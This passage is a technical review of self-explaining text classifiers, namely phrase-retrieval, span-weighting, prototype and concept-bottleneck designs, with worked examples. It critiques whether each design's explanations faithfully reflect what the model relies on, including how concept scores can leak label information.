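Rajagopal and colleagues compared the labels from the explanation layers with those from the main output. On SST-2 with XLNet, the F1 score for agreement was 96.6% for the local layer and 100% for the global layer. They take this as evidence that the local and retrieved phrases lead to the same predictions as the model.

We should expect high agreement because all three outputs share a network and learn from the same labels. Even two unrelated classifiers that are each 95% accurate on a two-label task must agree on at least 90% of sentences, since they disagree only when one of them is wrong. They can also agree on every label for different reasons. One might call the "charming and often affecting journey" positive because of "charming" and the other because of "affecting".

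Deleting phrases is a closer test of what the main classifier used. When Rajagopal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked local phrases from 50 sentences, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, while the accuracy of people who labelled the shortened sentences fell by only 7%. This is the paper's best evidence that the local layer finds phrases that matter to the classifier.

But they didn't remove randomly chosen phrases of the same length for comparison. Some deletions left very little text. The classifier changed its label from negative to positive when "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" became "unflinch" and when "holden caulfield did it better" became "holden caulfield". Removing almost everything from a sentence would probably change many labels even if the ranking were poor.

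### What the human judges saw

Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain's explanations of 50 sentences with those from influence functions and from a method that highlights important words. Rajagopal and colleagues report a 32% gain in how often the students found that an explanation adequately justified the prediction, and a 29% gain in how often they found it more understandable. The students also gave SelfExplain the highest average rating for trust.

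The judges saw the correct and predicted labels next to each explanation but had no information about how the classifier worked. They could judge whether the phrases made a good case for the label, which is plausibility, but not whether the classifier had used them.

In a smaller test, three judges predicted the classifier's output for 16 sentences, with and without explanations. Half of the outputs for each label were correct and half were incorrect, so the judges could not succeed just by knowing the true sentiment. The explanations improved their predictions by an average of 22%. If this means percentage points, they got about 11 more of the 48 answers right.

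The judges saw an explanation of the same sentence whose label they had to predict, a setup that Hase and Bansal deliberately avoid. A judge who sees "infuriating" next to a sentence can guess "negative" without understanding the classifier. The result is encouraging, but it comes from very few people and doesn't separate the effects of the two layers.

### Weighted spans that feed the output

A classifier from the year before does use its explanation to compute the label. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Explaining Structures Improve NLP Models*, give a weight to every *span*, meaning every unbroken run of words in the text. A sentence of 18 words has 171 of them. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the final vectors that RoBERTa gives to the first and last words of a span. The classifier combines them into a span vector h(i, j), scores that vector, and averages all the span vectors by weight:

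h(i, j) = F(hᵢ, hⱼ)

α(i, j) = exp(ĥ · h(i, j)) / Σ exp(ĥ · h(i′, j′))

h̃ = Σ α(i, j) h(i, j)

F is a learned function, ĥ is a learned vector, and the sum in the second line runs over all spans. The output layer computes the label from h̃ alone. Training also rewards a large Σ α², which equals 1 if one span has all the weight and 0.5 if two spans share it equally. This pushes the classifier to rely on few spans.

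Changing the weights can therefore change the label. On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, the classifier reached 57.8% and plain RoBERTa reached 56.4%. A version with equal weights for all spans reached 56.2%, so the learned weights are useful, but we can't infer from these scores how to interpret the weight of any particular span.

One difficulty is that a weight is always positive, so it doesn't show which label the span supports. For that we need the output layer's vector u_y for each label y. The score for the label is

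u_y · h̃ = Σ α(i, j) (u_y · h(i, j))

so each span contributes its weight times u_y · h(i, j). A span with weight 0.6 and a product of 0.5 contributes 0.3, while one with weight 0.3 and a product of 2 contributes 0.6. The span with the largest weight is then not the one that contributes most to the label. Sun, Fan and colleagues justify using the weights alone with an approximation that leaves out how a change in a span's vector would change the weights. They had criticised gradient-based methods for being approximate as well.

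It is also unclear what a span's vector represents. The vector for "the hinge broke" uses only the vectors of "the" and "broke". "Hinge" can affect it only through earlier layers of the network, which mix information from neighbouring words into those two vectors. These layers also mix in information from words outside the span. In "Nothing about it was funny", the span "was funny" could have nearly all the weight and still lead to "negative", because its vector includes information from "Nothing". The weight correctly measures how much the vector counts, but a reader will think it measures how much the two words count.

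Attention weights have the same problem, and the 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes this classifier as a form of attention over spans.

Sun, Fan and colleagues' own tests fit this concern. A model trained on full sentences reached only 38.4% accuracy on SST-5 when given just the highest-weighted span of each sentence. Spans and rationales from three other methods did worse, at 32.5% to 35.2%, so the weights do identify comparatively useful text. But the top span alone is clearly not enough to reproduce the classifier's behavior on the whole sentence. Some of the loss may come from omitting spans with smaller weights, and some from testing on fragments unlike the training sentences.

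Scores were higher in two reversed tests, where models trained on the top spans alone got 42.9% right on other top spans and 54.9% on full sentences. The spans are evidently good training material, but these scores are weak evidence of how the original classifier used them. Sun, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well on all three tests by returning the whole text as its explanation.

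They also tried rewriting the top span by translating it into German and back, keeping the new wording if it changed the label. With an older recurrent network as the classifier, this cut accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 84.86% to 0.86%, while the best method that replaces single words cut it to 2.00%. In one review, replacing "film buff" with "cinephile" and "must-see" with "must-have" changed the label from positive to negative. The spans clearly can affect the label, but the experiment did not test other spans of similar length, and rewriting those might also have changed the label of a classifier this fragile.

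### Putting the retrieved phrases on the path

The span classifier provides no model-level explanation. The vector ĥ is the same for every text, but people can't interpret it, and the span vectors scored with it depend on context. SelfExplain could come closer to a model-level explanation if it used the global layer's label as its output, because the retrieved phrases would then determine the label. This change would not reduce accuracy on SST-2, where the global layer's label always matched the main output.

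One could also give the global layer each stored phrase on its own and record the label it predicts. This would produce a dictionary of phrases and labels that holds for all inputs, but it would not explain why the network retrieves a given phrase for a given sentence. Some entries might also be strange. If the layers agreed on "very bad" as they did elsewhere, the global layer predicted "negative" from phrases such as "held my interest".

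## Prototype classifiers: a finite set of examples and an opaque measure of similarity

A prototype classifier labels a text by its distances to a limited set of learned vectors, called prototypes. A prototype has the same form as an encoded text, so people can find the training texts closest to it and read them as examples of what the classifier compares new texts with. SelfExplain also displays phrases from its training data, but its labels don't depend on them. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out this difference from its own classifier, ProtoTEx, which labels texts using only the distances.

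### From distances to a label

A pretrained network, the encoder, first turns the text into a vector x. The classifier then measures the squared distance from x to each prototype pⱼ, and a linear layer multiplies the distances by a weight for each label k and adds them up:

dⱼ = ‖x − pⱼ‖²

scoreₖ = Σ wₖⱼ dⱼ

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. ProtoTEx's linear layer has no constant term, so the text can affect the label only through its distances to the prototypes.

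Real encoders produce vectors with around a thousand entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the encoder places the lamp review at (1, 2). Prototype A lies among complaints about broken products, and prototype B lies among praise for sturdy ones. Each prototype has a weight of −0.4 for its own label and 0 for the other. The nonzero weights are negative because a large distance from a prototype should count against its label.

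| Prototype | Squared distance to the review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (1, 1) | 0² + 1² = 1 | −0.4 to "negative" |
| B, at (3.5, 2.5) | 2.5² + 0.5² = 6.5 | −2.6 to "positive" |

"Negative" leads by 2.2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.90.

### Keeping prototypes near texts and apart from each other

A prototype that lies far from every training text would be impossible to read. ProtoTEx therefore adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong labels, where m is the number of prototypes and n the number of training texts:

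L₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − xᵢ‖²

L₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − pⱼ‖²

L₁ pulls each prototype towards its nearest training text, and L₂ pulls each training text towards its nearest prototype. Suppose there are three training texts, at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 5). The squared distance is 1 from the first text to prototype A and 0.5 from the second to prototype B, so L₁ is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The squared distance from the third text to its nearest prototype is 12.5, which raises L₂ to (1 + 0.5 + 12.5)/3 ≈ 4.67. Both prototypes are close enough to a training text to be readable, but neither is a good example of the third text.

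Neither term prevents two prototypes from ending up in the same place. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, add a separation term, which penalises a text's similarity to prototypes of other labels, and a diversity term, which penalises prototypes for being similar to each other. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, use a simple version of the diversity term, the average size of the product between two different prototypes:

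diversity = (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ |pᵢ · pⱼ|

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) reduces the distance between each text and the K farthest prototypes of its own label, and increases the distance between the text and the K nearest prototypes of other labels. Setting K to 1 produced the most prototypes with a nearest training text that no other prototype shared. Larger values of K made the classifier slightly more accurate, but many more prototypes then had the same nearest training text.

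ProtoTEx spreads its prototypes out by rescaling the distances. Das and colleagues looked up the five nearest training sentences for each of 20 prototypes, which could have given up to 100 different sentences. They found 17 without rescaling and 88 with it.

### One prototype for sentences without propaganda

Das and colleagues trained ProtoTEx to detect propaganda in 21,230 sentences from news articles, 35.2% of which contain propaganda. Those sentences share recognisable features, such as loaded language or exaggeration, while the others may have nothing in common except lacking those features. A classifier with prototypes only for propaganda could recognise a sentence without propaganda only by its distance from all the prototypes, and it would have no example of that label to show.

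ProtoTEx therefore has 19 prototypes for propaganda and one *negative prototype* for everything else. Training alternates between moving the prototypes towards the texts and moving the texts towards the prototypes. It handles the two labels separately so that sentences without propaganda form their own cluster.

The table compares F1 scores. The last column averages the scores for the two labels.

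| Classifier | F1 for propaganda | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large, the encoder ProtoTEx uses | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest training texts, encoded by BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Simpler ProtoTEx, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx without rescaled distances | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

ProtoTEx matches the average score of its own encoder with an ordinary output layer, so the prototypes hardly lower performance here. The negative prototype's contribution is harder to determine, because the simpler version without it also lacks the alternating training.

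### A short inventory and an exact sum

At the model level, the reader gets a list of prototypes with their weights. Friedrich and colleagues' classifier, Proto-Trex, has ten prototypes. In one version trained on film reviews, the negative ones include "dull, lifeless, and amateurishly assembled" and "stale, futile scenario", and the positive ones include "an enthralling, entertaining feature". This list is much shorter than a description of several hundred convolutional filters. It also applies to every input, because a text's label depends only on its similarities to the ten prototypes.

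Some sets of prototypes are so large that few people would read them all. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000.

People can also edit the prototypes. Friedrich and colleagues replaced one prototype, a long complaint about customer service, with "They offer a bad service" and retrained the final layer. Accuracy on Yelp reviews went from 93.64% to 93.79%.

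At the prediction level, the reader gets the exact contribution of each prototype to the score. Proto-Trex uses cosine similarity instead of distance, so a prototype's contribution is its similarity to the text times its weight. These are the four largest contributions for the review "I really like the good food and kind service here":

| Prototype (opening words) | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
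|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!! Service was great" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The prototype that contributes most is the least similar of the four, and its text mentions neither food nor service. The most similar one contributes about a quarter as much. An explanation that lists the most similar prototypes can therefore mislead readers about what determined the label.

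Listing only the top prototype can also mislead because two inputs can share it and still get different labels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with penguin photographs. Five prototypes contribute to two labels, with weights of (10, 10, 7, 0, 0) for "emperor penguin" and (0, 0, 5, 10, 15) for "royal penguin". A photo with similarities of (1, 3, 1, 8, 2) scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. Its top prototype is the fourth, a royal penguin's beak, which seems a good explanation. A second photo, with similarities of (6, 7, 1, 8, 2), has the same top prototype with the same similarity, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

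The top prototype is thus not a sufficient reason for the label. The same can be true in text classifiers with a linear layer over similarities. Soria and colleagues propose listing enough similarities to guarantee the label, but this can make the explanation longer.

### Removing prototypes

To test whether the prototypes mattered, Friedrich and colleagues removed the top prototype for each film review and measured accuracy again. With an encoder called SBERT, accuracy fell from 80.05% to 69.66%. With GPT-2, an early language model, it fell from 84.57% to 49.91%. These figures weight the two labels equally, so guessing would score 50%. The GPT-2 version evidently depended on a single prototype for many of its correct labels.

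They also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the usual way, by deleting words from the reviews. Comprehensiveness was 0.22 with SBERT and 0.12 with GPT-2, and sufficiency was −0.08 and 0.02. But they deleted words that people had marked as important, so the scores show that the classifier relies on much the same words as people do. They don't show whether the prototypes explain its labels.

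Xie and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to prototypes. They removed the most similar 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of prototypes, or kept only those, and measured the relative change in the predicted label's score. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the top prototypes, and sufficiency, for which lower is better, generally fell as they kept more. Removing the least similar prototypes had little effect.

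These trends are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two scores measure the same thing. The label's score s is a sum of contributions. If the selected prototypes contribute c, then

comprehensiveness = (s − (s − c)) / s = c/s

sufficiency = (s − c) / s = 1 − c/s

If the selected prototypes contribute 4 out of a total of 10, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.6. With prototypes in a linear layer, either score can be calculated from the other, which is not always possible with words.

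Removal tests operate on the vectors, so they also don't evaluate the texts that readers see. If someone shuffled those texts so that "stale, futile scenario" stood for a positive prototype, every removal score would stay the same.

The results of tests with people do depend on which texts are displayed. Xie and colleagues asked three workers to predict Proto-lm's output on two tasks, with 50 examples each. One task was to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the other was to judge whether a passage answers a question. When shown the five most similar prototypes, the workers correctly predicted 90.0% of the outputs on the sentiment task and 92.0% on the question task. Their accuracy was 87.3% and 90.3% with LIME, and 42.3% and 48.7% with randomly chosen prototypes.

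The lead over LIME is small given so few examples. The classifier was about 97% accurate on the sentiment task, so a worker who judged the sentence correctly would nearly always match it. The low scores with random prototypes suggest that workers relied on the prototypes even when the sentence was clear. If the most similar prototypes usually belong to the predicted label, they reveal the answer, as SelfExplain's phrases could. Das and colleagues also tested ProtoTEx's explanations on non-experts, who benefited only when the classifier was accurate enough.

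### Similar in what respect?

People see a prototype only through its nearest training texts, which may not be close to it. In the worked example, the training text closest to prototype B is at (3, 2). The squared distance from this text to the lamp review is 4, whereas the squared distance from B is 6.5. If the classifier used the displayed text in place of B, the probability of "negative" would be 0.77 instead of 0.90.

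Proto-Trex avoids this mismatch for prototypes that stand for whole texts. It moves each prototype onto its nearest training text and then retrains the final layer, so the displayed text is the prototype. This can reduce accuracy. With the text encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, accuracy fell from 93.41% to 87.16% on Yelp reviews and from 80.74% to 67.75% on toxic comments. Friedrich and colleagues found the step unsuitable for prototypes made of a few words, whose vectors depend heavily on context. For those prototypes, the nearest text remains an approximation.

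Even when a prototype exactly matches a text, it does not show what the encoder treats as similar. One of Proto-Trex's negative prototypes for Yelp is a complaint from a customer who was seated 30 minutes late and waited an hour and a half for the main course. Suppose a new review reads "We waited an hour for a table and it was worth every minute." A reader who thinks the prototype stands for long waits may expect "negative", while one who thinks it stands for angry customers may expect "positive". Both interpretations fit the prototype, and even a list of all the weights would not tell the readers which label the model will predict, because they cannot work out the new review's similarities without running the encoder.

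An example from ProtoTEx has the same difficulty. The sentence to be classified describes a "feeding frenzy" over a scandal. It clearly resembles one of the retrieved sentences, which calls an investigation a "witch hunt". But another retrieved sentence asks whether the FBI thinks people won't speculate about what happened. The model may have retrieved it because it also concerns a scandal, because it has a similar tone, or only because it too is propaganda.

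Research on images has examined this problem more closely. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts could lead a prototype network to incoherent decisions. The network's measure of similarity can therefore differ from human judgement. A later review, *This looks like what?* (2025), notes that it is still unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or something else. One option it discusses is to change a single property of the input and check whether the prototype still responds.

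One could do the same with the restaurant review by shortening the wait or removing the praise, then measuring the similarity again. That would explain one review's similarity to one prototype, but readers would need many such tests to agree on what the prototype stands for.

The formula for squared distance shows how much depends on the encoder. In the two-prototype example, the lead of "negative" over "positive" is

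0.4(‖x − p_B‖² − ‖x − p_A‖²) = 0.8 x · (p_A − p_B) + 6.6

The squares of x cancel, leaving a linear function of x, the encoder's vector. An ordinary output layer also computes a linear function of x, which may be part of why ProtoTEx could match BART-large. The prototypes make the final step readable, but that step was already simple, and the complicated part is how the encoder computes x. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability of the underlying language model limits that of Proto-lm.

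### Prototypes for a model that has none

Since 2025, researchers have also used prototypes to explain language models that classify text when prompted. ProtoSurE, a system by Wei and colleagues, is a *surrogate*, a second classifier that imitates the language model. It splits a text into sentences, compares each sentence with 10 to 100 prototypes, and adds up the resulting scores for each label. It learns from the labels the language model gave, correct or not, and from estimates of which words the language model relied on.

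Sentence-level prototypes help with mixed reviews, which a prototype for whole texts can't represent well. *ProtoSiTex* (2025), a paper on a "semi-interpretable" prototype classifier, gives the example of a hotel guest who loved the view but found the staff rude.

Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on four language models with three to eight billion parameters, using four datasets. On average, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model for 89.58% of texts. Agreement ranged from 98.7% for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews to 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on sorting encyclopedia entries into four categories. For about three in ten of those encyclopedia entries, ProtoSurE therefore explains a label that the language model didn't give.

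Where the labels agree, the sum over prototypes is an exact account of ProtoSurE's decision. But the language model never compared the text with those prototypes, and Wei and colleagues warn that the explanations are only as faithful to that model as the surrogate's approximation of it.

A direct test on the language models deleted the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and measured the drop in each model's own confidence, known as comprehensiveness. The drop was larger than for four post-hoc methods in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that ProtoSurE finds sentences that affect the language model's predictions, but it doesn't show that they do so because they resemble a particular prototype.

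The prototypes' names are also open to interpretation. Wei and colleagues describe Prototype 4 as staff friendliness when explaining a favourable hotel review, but as staff issues when explaining an unfavourable one. If both explanations come from the same trained surrogate with a linear final layer, the prototype has the same weights in both, so praise and complaints about staff would push the prediction towards the same label. A reader who saw only one explanation would probably misjudge how the prototype affects the other review.

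Two projects build prototypes into language models themselves. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention with a module in which prototypes pass information between words. They report that some prototypes come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman". In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use prototypes to predict the next word. Their models, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, were at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate on average than comparable ordinary models.

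In the models of Ley and colleagues, each prototype raises or lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary in fixed proportions. A reader can therefore see what a prototype does to the output without guessing from training texts, though what activates it still depends on the network. The model adds up the contributions of its active prototypes and then adds a residual, which is whatever part of the network's final vector z the prototypes fail to reproduce:

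scores = W(z − Σ aᵢpᵢ) + Σ aᵢWpᵢ = Wz

Here aᵢ is the similarity of z to prototype i, and W converts vectors into word scores. The prototype terms cancel, so the scores are the same as they would be without prototypes. Removing a prototype changes the output only if the residual stays fixed, and Ley and colleagues suppress unwanted behaviour by removing prototypes in this way. They note that when the residual dominates, the model is relying on information that the prototypes don't capture.

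## Concept and topic classifiers: readable weights on scores that are hard to check

A prototype gets its meaning from nearby training texts, and readers can disagree about what it means. A *concept bottleneck* instead scores each text on a list of concepts named in advance, such as "service", and a simple layer, usually a linear one, computes the label from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for images, using concepts that experts had chosen.

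Suppose a classifier for restaurant reviews has three concepts and receives this text: "The lobster was superb, but our waiter forgot us twice and the bill was steep."

| Concept | Weight | Score for this review | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.0 | +1 | +2.0 |
| Service | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Value for money | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to −0.5, so the label is negative, with a probability of 0.62. The weights are the same for every review and serve as the model-level explanation, while the contributions are the prediction-level explanation for this review. Even the largest weight, the one on food, contributes zero when a review doesn't mention food.

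This calculation works like that of a linear word classifier, but with three features instead of thousands. If every score is −1, 0 or +1, a reader can work out the label for all 27 combinations. But the classifier must first derive the scores from the review's text, and the table doesn't show how it arrived at −1 for service in this review.

### Letting a language model propose and score the concepts

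Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for both jobs. Their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. In each round it looks for training texts that have similar concept scores but large prediction errors. If the only concepts so far are atmosphere and food quality, a three-star review that praises both but complains about the short menu has the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. Given such examples, GPT-4 might propose "menu variety", which separates them. The system keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts by more than a set threshold. It stops after 30 rounds, so no task has more than 30 concepts, compared with hundreds of thousands of phrases in SelfExplain.

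Each concept comes with a question, a list of possible answers and a guide to choosing among them. GPT-4 answers the question for each text and quotes a supporting snippet, and the system converts the answer to +1, −1 or 0. Ludan and colleagues regard the weights as the global explanation, and the scores and snippets as the local one. The linear layer computes the prediction from the scores alone, without the snippets.

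TBM was trained on 250 examples for most tasks and compared with five other classifiers. The table gives average accuracy on three sentiment tasks and on six other tasks, including sorting news by topic and detecting fake news.

| Classifier | Sentiment | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier | 64.3% | 49.4% |
| BERT | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT | 82.5% | 71.8% |
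| GPT-4, shown up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on the task | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| TBM | 89.6% | 74.5% |

GPT-4 is the most informative comparison, because TBM relies on it for every score. TBM's lead on sentiment comes entirely from one dataset of poems, where it got 80.0% right and GPT-4 got 62.8%. On the other two datasets they are level, at 94.4% and 94.6%. TBM fell furthest behind the best model on fake news, where it scored 75.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides naturally into parts that can be measured separately and added up, whereas the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it.

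Three of the paper's authors then judged the concepts for six datasets and considered 25% of them redundant. Redundant concepts make the weights harder to interpret. If "service" and "staff friendliness" always had the same score, weights of 1.5 and 0 would give the same labels as 0.75 and 0.75, so neither weight alone would show how much service matters.

Another 15% of the concepts were more or less the label itself. "Customer recommendation", one of the two most important concepts in the paper's restaurant example, seems close to this, since recommending a restaurant is nearly the same as rating it. Ludan and colleagues call such concepts leaky, but in most of the literature "leakage" means a different problem, described below.

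Crowd workers answered the same concept questions as a check on the scores. On the median concept, GPT-4's answers matched the workers' 89.3% of the time for restaurant reviews and 54.9% of the time for fake news. One troublesome fake-news concept was "fact checking", which GPT-4 judged without access to any outside source. The fake-news classifier's weights are as easy to read as the restaurant classifier's, but they multiply scores that people would often dispute.

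The list of concepts can still expose a flaw that single explanations might not. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, TBM's concepts included some that concern only one of the two sentences, such as "hypothesis truthfulness". Earlier research had found that the dataset can be partly solved using cues from only one of the sentences.

### Hundreds of concepts without a language model at prediction time

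Each concept added to TBM requires more calls to GPT-4. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts, and scoring each one on 476 concepts would take over 266 million calls. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT only to propose concepts for each label. This gave 248 concepts in total for Yelp reviews and 476 for DBpedia.

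Their classifier, CB-LLM, then learns to score texts in four steps:

1. A sentence-embedding network turns each concept and each training text into a vector. The product of the two vectors is a provisional score.
2. A correction step sets that score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept came from the list for a different label than the text's true one.
3. RoBERTa and an added layer, with one unit per concept, learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
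4. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the units' positive outputs. A penalty pushes many of its weights to zero.

The correction made a large difference to accuracy:

| | Film-review sentences | Yelp | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa without a bottleneck | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

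Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate concept scores, but the correction also makes the scores depend on the label. For example, a favourable review might describe a restaurant as "a bit overpriced, but worth it". "Overpriced" presumably comes from the list for negative reviews, so the correction sets its target to zero even though the review contains the word. A unit that learns from such targets will tend to respond to high prices only when the review is negative overall. This would also raise accuracy, but the unit's name would be a worse description of what it detects.

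In one of two surveys testing the explanations, crowd workers saw a concept and the texts on which its unit had responded most strongly, and rated the match from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline 2.75, but the researchers had built the baseline themselves by combining two earlier designs, with concept labels from a small Llama model on only 1,000 texts per dataset. On film-review sentences the two tied at 3.47. The survey covered only the texts that each unit scored highest. A unit can respond most strongly to complaints about price and still give uninformative or misleading scores to most other reviews, much as a convolutional filter can respond to a second family of phrases that doesn't appear among its top n-grams.

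In the other survey, workers compared the concepts that contributed most to a prediction with the baseline's. They found CB-LLM's explanation clearly better in 27.7% of comparisons and clearly worse in 14.8%. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues call this "contribution faithfulness", but the workers could judge only whether the explanations were plausible.

### How a score comes to carry more than its name

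Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about the label beyond what the concept itself provides. Suppose two reviews praise the food, complain about the price and never mention service. One customer loved the atmosphere and left a positive review, while the other hated it and left a negative one. The three-concept classifier has no score for atmosphere. Both reviews have the same correct scores, +1 for food, 0 for service and −1 for price, so no choice of weights can separate them. The classifier gives each a total of 2.0 + 0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and labels both positive.

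If the scores can now take any value between −1 and +1, and the whole classifier is trained to predict the label, the network can lower its error by giving the first review +0.2 for service and the second −0.8. The totals become 1.3 and −0.2, and both labels are correct. The arithmetic is still exact, but each explanation now cites service for a review that doesn't discuss it. The model-level explanation is also wrong, because part of the weight of 1.5 on "service" measures the effect of atmosphere.

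Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the problem persists even when the scoring network never sees the labels. They trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset from which they had removed every 4 and 5. A second network then had to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have done no better than chance (50%), but it got 69% right.

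The scores were probabilities that depended on how far an image lay from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so small differences between low scores revealed which digit the image probably showed. Similarly, a review that doesn't mention service might get a slightly higher service score if its tone is warm.

Mahinpei and colleagues also studied what happens when a concept is missing. They generated data from three independent numbers and labelled each case by whether at least two of the numbers were positive. The signs of the first two numbers determine the label when they agree, but leave both labels equally likely when they differ. A classifier that used those two correct signs ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, which is the best possible from those signs alone. A bottleneck with the same two concepts,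 trained jointly with its final layer, reached 99.9%. Its two scores must have carried information about the third number, and either score alone partly predicted that number's sign.

Adding a spare, unnamed score to absorb the missing concept did not solve this problem, because the spare score did not reliably pick up the third number and sometimes carried information about the first two. Removing correlations between scores did not solve it either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

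A more direct remedy is to round each score to "present" or "absent" before computing the label, as *hard* bottlenecks do (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this among other remedies). In the digit example, rounding would turn every score into "no", so the scores would carry no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a lot of information about simple data. CB-LLM has hundreds of concepts and doesn't round their scores. TBM's three-valued scores leave less room for unintended information, but GPT-4 reads the whole review before it answers each question, so a generally angry review might still get −1 for service when it deserves 0.

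### Measurements in text classifiers

High accuracy doesn't show that a bottleneck is free of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance. Detecting it requires comparing the scores the classifier computes with the correct ones.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this comparison with a measure from earlier work called concept-task leakage:

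CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the correct score for concept i, ĉᵢ is the computed score and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and I is how much of that uncertainty a score removes. With two equally common labels, H(y) is 1 bit. If correct service scores remove 0.10 bits and the computed ones remove 0.30, the leakage is 0.20. Inter-concept leakage applies the same comparison to the information that two concepts' scores give about each other.

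These are their results for news topics, with text as the only input and the smaller CLIP network as the encoder. Concept error is the typical gap between computed and correct scores.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Concept error | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 90.6% | – | – | – |
| Final layer trained on correct scores | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
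| Design adapted from CB-LLM | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 | 0.050 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| f-CBM, the paper's own design | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The two most accurate bottlenecks leaked the most. If the four news topics are equally common, H(y) is 2 bits, and CT-CBM's leakage of 0.244 means that a typical score carries about half a bit more information about the topic than its concept should. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduced CT-CBM, which uses a small language model to label the concepts and adds important, identifiable ones until the set is complete. During training, a side channel carries what the concepts miss, and the system removes it afterwards, but this evidently did not stop the scores from leaking. Some researchers worked on both CT-CBM and f-CBM.

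CB-LLM trains its final layer after its concept layer, but for the CB-LLM row, Moreau and colleagues trained the two together, which makes the concept scores more likely to leak information. The row's large concept error may also be partly an artefact, because this design trains scores to have the right proportions, whatever their overall size.

f-CBM adds the leakage measure, in squared form, to the quantity that training minimises. It also replaces each weight in the final layer with a learned curve, so that a concept's contribution can level off once its score is high. The contributions still add up, and a reader can plot one curve per concept and label. A more flexible final layer puts less pressure on the scores to make up for what a straight line cannot express. In tests on news articles with photographs, the leakage penalty cut leakage by 73% and the curves cut it by 30%, while accuracy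 fell by about 0.2 percentage points or less.

The same articles provide a clear example of leakage. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but it also differed among articles about food, music and technology. Later in training, those three groups had nearly the same scores.

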